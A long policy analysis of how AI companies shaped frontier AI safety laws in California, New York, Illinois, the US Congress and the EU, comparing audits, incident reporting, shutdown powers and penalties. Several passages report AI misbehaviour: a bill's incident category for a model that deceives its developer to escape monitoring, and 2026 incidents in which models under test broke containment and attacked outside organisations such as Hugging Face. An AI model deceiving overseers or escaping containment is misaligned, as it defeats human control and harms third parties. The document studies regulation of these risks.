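TechNet's representative objected to the audits in May, telling a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection has some merit, since two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. It also served the interests of TechNet's members, who would prefer not to be audited.

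In California and New York, legislators removed audit requirements amid industry opposition. In Illinois, two of the companies that would be audited supported the requirement, and it became law. These outcomes are consistent with the idea that a strict provision can pass only when the leading developers accept it.

But Illinois differed in other ways. Its legislature debated the bill after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, alluded to Mythos when arguing that the dangers were real. Legislators may therefore have become more willing to require audits for the same reason the companies did. Illinois also had two earlier state laws to build on and a governor who had never vetoed a frontier AI bill.

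Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that the audits check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company that promises four inadequate precautions and takes all four passes, even if its model is still dangerous.

SB 1047 would have required auditors to check compliance with the bill's own duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic worried in August 2024 that this could distract auditors from the main safety issues. Illinois adopted a narrower audit that avoids this problem, which may help explain why the companies could accept it.

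### What each text requires

The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws. The duties shown for the laws are those of large developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
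| **Outside audit** | Yearly, from 2026 | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 |
| **Ability to shut the model down** | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents in Illinois, CSIS gives the deadline as 15 days, while Dougherty reports 72 hours.

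SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in their penalties. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53 lets California seek at most $1 million per violation. However, SB 1047's larger fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 lets the state fine a company for failing to publish a required document.

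### Massachusetts, later California bills and child safety

Massachusetts legislators have considered two approaches. CSIS describes S. 2630 as close to SB 53, with the same reporting deadlines, whistleblower protection and optional outside assessment. The language that Anthropic supported in 2026 went further. According to Tokmakov, it would require leading companies to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, and the attorney general would enforce the requirement. Supporters had attached this language to a borrowing and economic development bill, which was still pending in mid-July.

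This proposal could reveal more about company influence than Illinois did, because OpenAI and Google opposed what Anthropic supported. If it became law, it would show that a strict provision can pass without agreement among the leading developers. A defeat would be harder to interpret, since legislators often drop unrelated provisions from a large spending bill.

OpenAI endorsed several more California bills in September 2026. The California legislature must pass most bills by 31 August in even-numbered years, so these endorsements came too late to change the text, though they could still have affected the governor's decision to sign. Crediting OpenAI with anything in the bills would require evidence of what it had asked for earlier in the year.

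California has also considered a voluntary approach. SB 813 would create panels of AI experts, academics and officials to write safety standards, and a new state commission would approve the panels. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7, according to *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

OpenAI took part more directly in drafting child safety rules. Early in 2026, the company and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had also supported SB 53, jointly proposed a California measure to protect young people who use AI. OpenAI clearly influenced the wording of a measure it co-wrote, but its effect on the level of protection has still to be shown. Judging that effect requires comparing the measure with what Common Sense Media would have proposed alone. It also requires considering whether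 that proposal would have passed against a well-funded opponent, because a weaker measure can protect more children if the stronger one would have failed.

OpenAI has other reasons to be active on children's safety. It endorsed the federal Kids Online Safety Act, and Lehane told Politico that Republican states might emphasize the issue more than the Democratic states had. The company also faces lawsuits over alleged harm to young users, so it benefits from showing that it supports protections for them.

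### Why the modest laws passed

In its 2026 study, CSIS compared nine frameworks and concluded that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. Six of the frameworks were state texts: the four in the table above, S. 2630 and Michigan's H.B. 4668. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic proposed.

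This conclusion is based on very few decisions. Only four of the six state texts had reached an outcome by July 2026. Three became law, and the fourth, California's strict bill, passed the legislature but failed because one governor vetoed it. The provisions that legislators removed from the texts add more evidence, but several were removed in the same negotiations, so they don't count as independent cases.

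One explanation is that the companies kept strict provisions out. CSIS says industry opposition probably contributed to the loss of rules against deploying dangerous models. Yet the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to withhold such models. SB 1047 and an early version of the RAISE Act would have written a similar restriction into law, but neither survived. Matching company practice was therefore not enough for a rule to pass. The laws that passed required companies to disclose their practices, but not to withhold dangerous models.

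The companies could reply that the two restrictions differed. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer decides which risks are intolerable, whereas under SB 1047 a court might have decided after the event. A developer could sincerely intend to withhold a dangerous model and still fear that a court would find that a safe one posed an unreasonable risk.

Legislators may also have dropped the strict provisions because those provisions were bad. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The bill regulated cloud companies and auditors as well as developers, and required a shutdown ability that European legislators had never seriously considered. On this view, the states tried an ambitious design, learned from the criticism and adopted something workable. Events since have weakened the argument that the danger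 was too speculative to justify strict rules, but they do not show that SB 1047's particular rules would have worked.

CSIS suggests a third explanation, which it calls a "lock-in effect". Once California had enacted SB 53, legislators elsewhere had a text that a large state had already accepted, and they moved towards it. New York's changes fit this explanation well. If it is right, all three laws depend heavily on the compromise that Wiener and Newsom reached in 2025, and are not three separate judgements that modest rules are best. Any influence companies had on that compromise would also have spread to other states without further lobbying.

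The same people also worked on many of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. Some of the advocacy groups active in both places shared funders. Similar laws can therefore come from a small community of experts and campaigners as well as from a few companies.

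Illinois requires a yearly audit, unlike California and New York, which is evidence against the view that only disclosure rules can pass. It is weaker evidence against the view that leading companies can block rules they dislike, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audit. Testing that second view would require a state to adopt a costly duty that both companies publicly opposed, and none of the three frontier laws clearly contains one.

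Michigan's H.B. 4668 may offer another test of company influence. It includes mandatory audits and covers some models that cost as little as $5 million to train, but CSIS suggests that legislators may soften it as they did the earlier bills. If they do, the record of who asked for each change, and when, will be better evidence of that influence than the final text.

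## The contest over a federal law in the United States

A federal law could replace most of what the states have enacted on frontier AI. The fight over such a law also gives unusually direct evidence of what the companies want. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for Congress, and by September Anthropic was showing congressional offices a bill it had written.

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws while offering little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Just Security describes federal preemption as the industry's fallback. Companies had first argued that existing law covered AI's risks, but legislators in 38 states rejected that argument with nearly 100 measures.

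After the Senate vote, supporters of overriding state AI laws had to offer federal rules in exchange, and they had to offer more as time went on. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that the stricter state law becomes, the less safety campaigners will concede in Congress.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI, released a compromise draft on 4 June. According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, Trahan said the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the bill.

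Most of the duties came from state law, and Bullock points out that some of the disclosure rules repeat SB 53 almost word for word. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives were at imminent risk), and hire a licensed outside auditor every six months. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

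Bullock still thought the federal draft was stronger than the state laws, because federal officials could write detailed rules under it. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that covers the required topics but says very little about them, and he gave xAI's framework as an example. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set standards for those auditors. Bullock expected the auditors to compete for clients by demanding little. The federal draft would let officials license auditors and set minimum standards for their work. Its weak point was enforcement, because a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to follow the auditor's advice.

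In return, Congress would override for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the override would not apply to laws on using or deploying models.

That line is hard to draw. No existing federal override uses the phrase, and Bullock expects judges to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. He cites a Supreme Court decision on a California ban on selling certain meat. The court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which a federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, judges could strike down a state rule on how companies offer chatbots to children if companies could obey it only by retraining the chatbot.

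The override would almost certainly have covered laws on much more than catastrophic risk, including a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have blocked stricter state laws that might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. Bullock concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework proposed so far, but that Congress should not pass it as written. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

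### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in June

OpenAI published its plan two days before the draft came out. The next day Altman visited Capitol Hill to promote it, meeting Speaker Mike Johnson and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, among others. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that the company wanted Congress to build on existing state measures, including the Illinois law. A federal law copied from state laws would replace those laws, which is the last stage of Lehane's "reverse federalism".

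This would give OpenAI the uniform rules it had long sought, and would add little to the rules it had already endorsed in Illinois or had to follow elsewhere. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were "growing impatient" as the states moved ahead of Congress.

The Institute for Security and Technology warned that OpenAI's plan could override state laws before federal safeguards existed. For example, if Congress cancelled the state laws on the day it passed an act, and officials then took 18 months to write the federal rules, developers would have neither set of duties during that time.

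Anthropic argued in June that the states should keep all their power to pass their own AI laws unless Congress passed a strong one, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. The Advanced AI Framework, which Amodei promoted that month, specified that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework itself. Even then, Anthropic wanted the override to cover only the subjects Congress had chosen to regulate, such as testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reports, and wanted the states to keep their authority where the text was ambiguous.

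The framework would require more of developers than the state laws do. They would have to run a security programme and publish regular reports on their overall risk. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. A laboratory that trained such a model, spent $1.5 billion on AI research and sold nothing would be covered, but the state laws would not require it to publish a framework.

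### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier safety. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the broader June framework. The new text addressed several complaints about the draft. It cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a category of incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

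The override was narrowed to subjects on which the bill set its own rules for catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock had called this kind of one-to-one exchange of state rules for federal ones "a very reasonable compromise". But the override no longer had a three-year limit, so states would lose authority over those subjects until Congress changed the law.

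The bill also gave the Secretary of Commerce power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the procedure:

1. An evaluator that finds such a risk tells the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
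3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings.

A court can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. After that, the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

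The bill also protects developers by barring any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the June export-control order against Anthropic rested on that ground, the bill would have made it unenforceable and let the company sue.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. According to CNA, the draft would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine each developer and its most advanced models. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on their findings. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

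Anthropic said the draft put its June framework into legislative language. Mowshowitz found the draft similar to the FRONTIER Act, which legislators had introduced three months earlier. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from Anthropic borrowing from Congress.

In the comparison below, the FRONTIER column follows the bill's text. The other column draws on CNA, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, and accounts by Cimino and outside readers of the draft.

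| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Published safety framework** | Yes, and Commerce sets minimum requirements | Yes, with almost no power for officials to write detailed rules |
| **Outside checks** | Yearly audit; the largest developers also need a licensed evaluator that reports at least every six months | Periodic evaluation by registered evaluators, with no licence |
| **Evaluator's warning of imminent danger** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
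| **Who can halt a model** | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| **Harm required** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| **Sources of risk** | Biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting alone; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
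| **Power over internal use** | Yes | Yes |
| **Other federal agencies** | Cannot halt a model on the same ground | Cannot halt a model |
| **Whistleblower protection** | None | Yes |
| **State rules overridden** | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | The same subjects, and state orders suspending a model |

Two of the features that drew criticism in October, the high level of harm and the exclusion of other agencies, were already in the FRONTIER Act. The main differences are who decides to halt a model, how much the government must prove, whether officials can set standards for evaluators, and what power the states keep.

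### The objections and Anthropic's replies

Nathan Calvin of Encode objected most strongly to the override. He wrote that it appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026), State Senator Scott Wiener asked whether the draft met the company's own June condition for replacing state law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said it did not. He considered it weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state law, including on reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. All three had worked on state laws that the draft would override, though this does not make their comparison wrong.

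Cimino replied that the draft left the states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their common law on liability. He said Anthropic would rewrite the override to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft included an override because some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere. That is plausible, but the FRONTIER Act already had sponsors from both parties with a narrower override, so Anthropic did not need to offer more to attract bipartisan interest.

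Critics also thought the government would rarely be able to meet the conditions for halting a model. As Calvin read the draft, officials would have to explain in detail why nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to their conclusion. The draft required the judge to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but did not mention the harm of leaving the model in use.

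Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of helping cause $50 billion in damage within a month, and suspending it for that month would cost the developer $300 million. The expected damage is $5 billion, so suspension is clearly worthwhile. But a judge whose instructions mention only the $300 million might hesitate, and might also doubt that a 10% chance counts as "imminent".

Cimino compared the procedure to workplace and chemical safety law, where courts can act quickly in an emergency. He said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz accepts that a workplace regulator can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. He argues that AI is different because some of its harms would be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue about it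 afterwards.

The test that courts apply may matter more than their speed. If a judge could issue a temporary order on reasonable suspicion, that would address most of Mowshowitz's concern while keeping the neutral decision-maker Anthropic wants.

Mother Jones criticized the required level of harm, pointing out that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud using AI would not count. Cimino said the figures came directly from California law and that it was "probably time" to reconsider them.

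He was right about where the figures came from, since SB 53 also uses 50 people and $1 billion. But California uses them to define the risks that a developer's framework must address, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold for what a framework must cover spares companies some paperwork, but a high threshold for stopping a model can leave a dangerous one in use. The FRONTIER Act uses the figures for both purposes, so this objection applies to it too.

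Evaluators were another weak point, because a developer could look for a lenient one. Bullock called licensing the "bare minimum" for preventing that, and Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to stop "evaluator shopping". Anthropic's June framework had mentioned evaluator licensing as a subject for federal law, so the omission of licensing is unlikely to have been accidental.

Bores asked how Anthropic could watch the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and still offer a bill based on its June ideas. Cimino listed two changes. The draft let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, and it required a report when a model escaped containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz called the first "a big improvement". The second appears to cover events like the Hugging Face attack, which caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion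 in damage.

Bullock gave Anthropic credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", which no other frontier developer had done. He preferred parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, because the draft would have evaluators work for the developer continuously and give them better access to information. But the draft gave officials far less power than FRONTIER to write rules and act in an emergency. He thought a new bill should go further than FRONTIER because support for AI safety laws had grown after July.

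Sacks, by contrast, said the draft's lower threshold for counting a system as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian-language news report. If the draft used the June framework's figure of 10^25 operations, a training run costing roughly $14 million could pass the threshold. But the framework also had a financial test, and a draft that kept that test would exempt almost every start-up.

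### How the draft fits the three positions

People who believe that careful companies improve the law can point out that Anthropic asked Congress to let a court stop it from using its own models internally, which goes well beyond SB 53. The company also promised changes within two days of the leak, but only after outsiders had seen the text. Without the leak, a congressional office might have adopted the weaker version while the public knew only about the stronger framework.

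The draft gives little support to the idea that Anthropic was trying to shut out competitors. It did not require developers to get a licence or wait for approval, and lenient evaluators would help Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic. Only the lower computing threshold might burden smaller companies.

The evidence better fits the third view, that companies use modest laws to avoid stricter ones. The draft would have overridden important state laws in exchange for a federal law that some of the people who wrote those state laws considered too weak. It would also have made it difficult to halt a model. But in 2026 Anthropic was also asking states for tougher rules. A company that only wanted weak law would have little reason to do that, unless it expected strict state laws to push Congress towards a federal deal.

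Distrust of the Trump administration, which Bullock thought could be an honest motive, also explains some of these features. After the June export-control order, Anthropic might well prefer a judge to a cabinet secretary and want officials to have little freedom to write rules. It might even oppose licences for evaluators, since an official who can revoke a licence can pressure the evaluator. But this distrust doesn't explain why a state court should be unable to halt a dangerous model.

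If Anthropic's revised text restores the states' powers and keeps the federal judge's role, distrust of the executive branch will look like the main motive. If the override stays broad, commercial interest will be the better explanation.

### The Senate talks and the November outline

A different bill, written by the Republicans John Thune (the majority leader) and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was under discussion in the Senate. According to Semafor, frontier developers and advocacy groups commented on the text before the public could see it. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year but reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far it should go. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

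Anthropic may have been part of the reason. The senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to an undated headline from the market news service Newsquawk, which cites sources who spoke to Punchbowl. If that is accurate, Anthropic had considerable influence over the timing. It is unclear from the headline whether the company wanted a stricter or weaker bill, so it is little help in judging whether that influence served the public.

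Semafor reported in June that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might have more say over the law. Mowshowitz expected Democrats to gain seats and warned against accepting a broad override before the new Congress met. He took Meta's withdrawal of $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm campaign as a sign that opponents of regulation were becoming weaker. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

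The White House's position was also uncertain. Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development as the work of "negative forces", CNA reported. But Thune said in September that the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

Amodei's November outline, with its embedded evaluators, safety thresholds and possible waiting period, was stricter than the leaked draft. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas on slowing development were too new to put into the draft. But the outline was still an essay rather than a bill that legislators could vote on.

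Sacks and Karpf want nearly opposite laws, but both judged Amodei's proposals by Anthropic's commercial interests and conduct. The leaked draft gave people a concrete reason for such distrust.

The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Under Trahan's proposed rewrite, which Obernolte had not accepted by 1 December, companies could still face different requirements in each state, so the industry would lose much of what it hoped to gain from a federal law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

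## What company participation did to the European rules

European Union legislators enacted binding rules for the most capable AI models in June 2024, when only a few developers had published safety frameworks. In the American states, the laws came after company frameworks. The European rules therefore help show how much company practice shapes a law.

### Lobbying on the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, would carry strict duties, while most others would carry few. General-purpose models fitted this plan badly because a customer could use the same model to write poems or to screen job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the developer should have duties too, or only the company that used the model for a high-risk purpose.

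OpenAI's staff met Commission officials about the Act in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classified systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. The company also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to what OpenAI had sought.

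OpenAI used its safety work to support these requests. In the paper, it described its safeguards at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and then warned that the law might still treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request. The paper is written evidence of a company using voluntary safety work to argue for a lighter law, which critics usually have to infer.

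It is less clear whether the argument persuaded anyone. Google and Microsoft also wanted the strictest duties to fall on the businesses that use a model, and some members of Parliament thought the high-risk label would cover many harmless activities. Parliament instead created a separate category for "foundation models", with lighter duties, which OpenAI said it supported.

Companies had more access to officials than other groups. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated that 78% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its earlier count for part of that year, in *Byte by byte* (2023), was 84 of 97 meetings, or 87%. Some imbalance was likely in any case, since the law mainly regulates companies.

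### Mistral and the final negotiations

Small European start-ups may have done the most influential lobbying in the last months of 2023. Mistral AI, a French developer, was a few months old and had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation while he was France's secretary of state for digital affairs. As an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, he argued that the proposed rules would in practice prohibit European language models.

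In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. It told them that the law should regulate uses of AI, not models, and the government adopted that position. France, Germany and Italy then resisted Parliament's plan. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had made a suggestion one week and seen the state act on it the next. But France already wanted its own AI industry, so the start-ups may mainly have given it better arguments for an existing policy.

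Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares what companies asked for with the law as enacted, based on accounts by Perrigo, Corporate Europe Observatory and CSIS.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default** | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Granted |
| **Regulate uses of AI, not models** | Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, OpenAI | Refused |
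| **Drop references to independent experts** | Microsoft | Largely granted: developers may evaluate their own models |
| **Drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material** | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Partly refused: developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| **Exempt models that are not yet on the market** | Microsoft | Still in dispute in 2026 |

The companies failed to keep models out of the law, but they weakened its requirements. Developers of models above the Act's computing threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Corporate Europe Observatory says negotiators deleted most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

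One apparent concession has since lost much of its value. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said the industry had tried to raise that threshold so that fewer models would qualify. In early 2024, only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. By May 2026, about eighteen models were, according to estimates cited by CSIS.

### Who drafted the Code of Practice

The Act states frontier developers' duties in a few broad phrases. Legislators left the details to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on the drafts.

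Some participants had more access than others. An investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Euronews, 2025). The groups also complained to the EU's Ombudsman that consultancies helping the Commission with the Code had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

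Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The American government also put pressure on the Commission, sending it a letter opposing the Code.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed all three, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. Meta refused to sign. Well-known Chinese developers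 such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are also missing from the list.

Signing the code of practice is weak evidence that a company likes the rules, because signing gives it less paperwork and more legal certainty. Even a company that had fought the Act could find that worthwhile. Meta and the Chinese developers, which did not sign, must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

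### Whether the drafters diluted the Code

Birhane and colleagues write that the Code was weakened at each stage until its human rights protections became optional. CSIS, however, found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. These findings are compatible because Birhane and colleagues compare the Code with its own earlier drafts, not with laws elsewhere.

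The final safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. When looking for other dangers, companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they have a lot of freedom to decide whether any are serious enough to assess further. There is therefore good reason to call the Code diluted on discrimination, but less reason to call it diluted on catastrophic risks.

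The Code's requirement for outside evaluation was also weakened, but it survived. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified people. Industry objected that this went beyond the Act, which doesn't require outside evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's drafters, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The drafters restored, with exceptions, something close to what Microsoft had asked legislators to remove in 2023. No American state required outside evaluation of frontier models at the time.

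The reporting rules are broader than American ones, but often slower. The Act counts a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment as a serious incident, and the Code sets these deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

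New York gives developers 72 hours for most incidents.

The penalties differ even more. A developer that breaks the European rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in turnover, about Anthropic's annual rate in August 2026, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

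### What the safety chapter took from companies

The Code's safety chapter is built around a safety framework like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, who found that company frameworks and the Code's safety measures had much in common. Several companies wrote or revised their frameworks while the experts were drafting the Code, so the similarity doesn't settle who copied whom. CSIS calls this process "coevolution".

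Manipulation is a clearer case of the Code going beyond company practice. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the final Code came out. The Code required signatories to assess manipulation, and OpenAI signed anyway. Google DeepMind, whose parent company also signed, added its manipulation threshold two months after the Code came out. The timing suggests that the Code may have prompted the addition, although Google could have been planning it already.

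The Code's cybersecurity measures may also have gone beyond what signatories were already doing. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to put the measures into effect.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine their developers until 2 August 2026. By then its AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

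In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

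The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. It arose from the summer's incidents, in which models under test broke out and attacked other organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, developers have much of the exemption that Microsoft requested in 2023. Microsoft's request may not have produced the Act's wording, however, since European product laws usually cover products only once they are on sale.

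On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents, including how many had happened and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were possible. Some news reports had already called the requests investigations, but her account suggests that the Commission was still gathering information.

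### Who sought the delay

In July 2025, a week before the Commission published the Code, more than 45 European business leaders asked for a two-year "clock stop" on the Act. Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs were among the companies involved, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Both later signed the Code.

That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act and the EU's privacy laws. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) describes an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that seven of eight major changes closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups. The match shows that the companies liked the proposals, but others may have wanted the same changes for different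 reasons. The final AI regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the changes.

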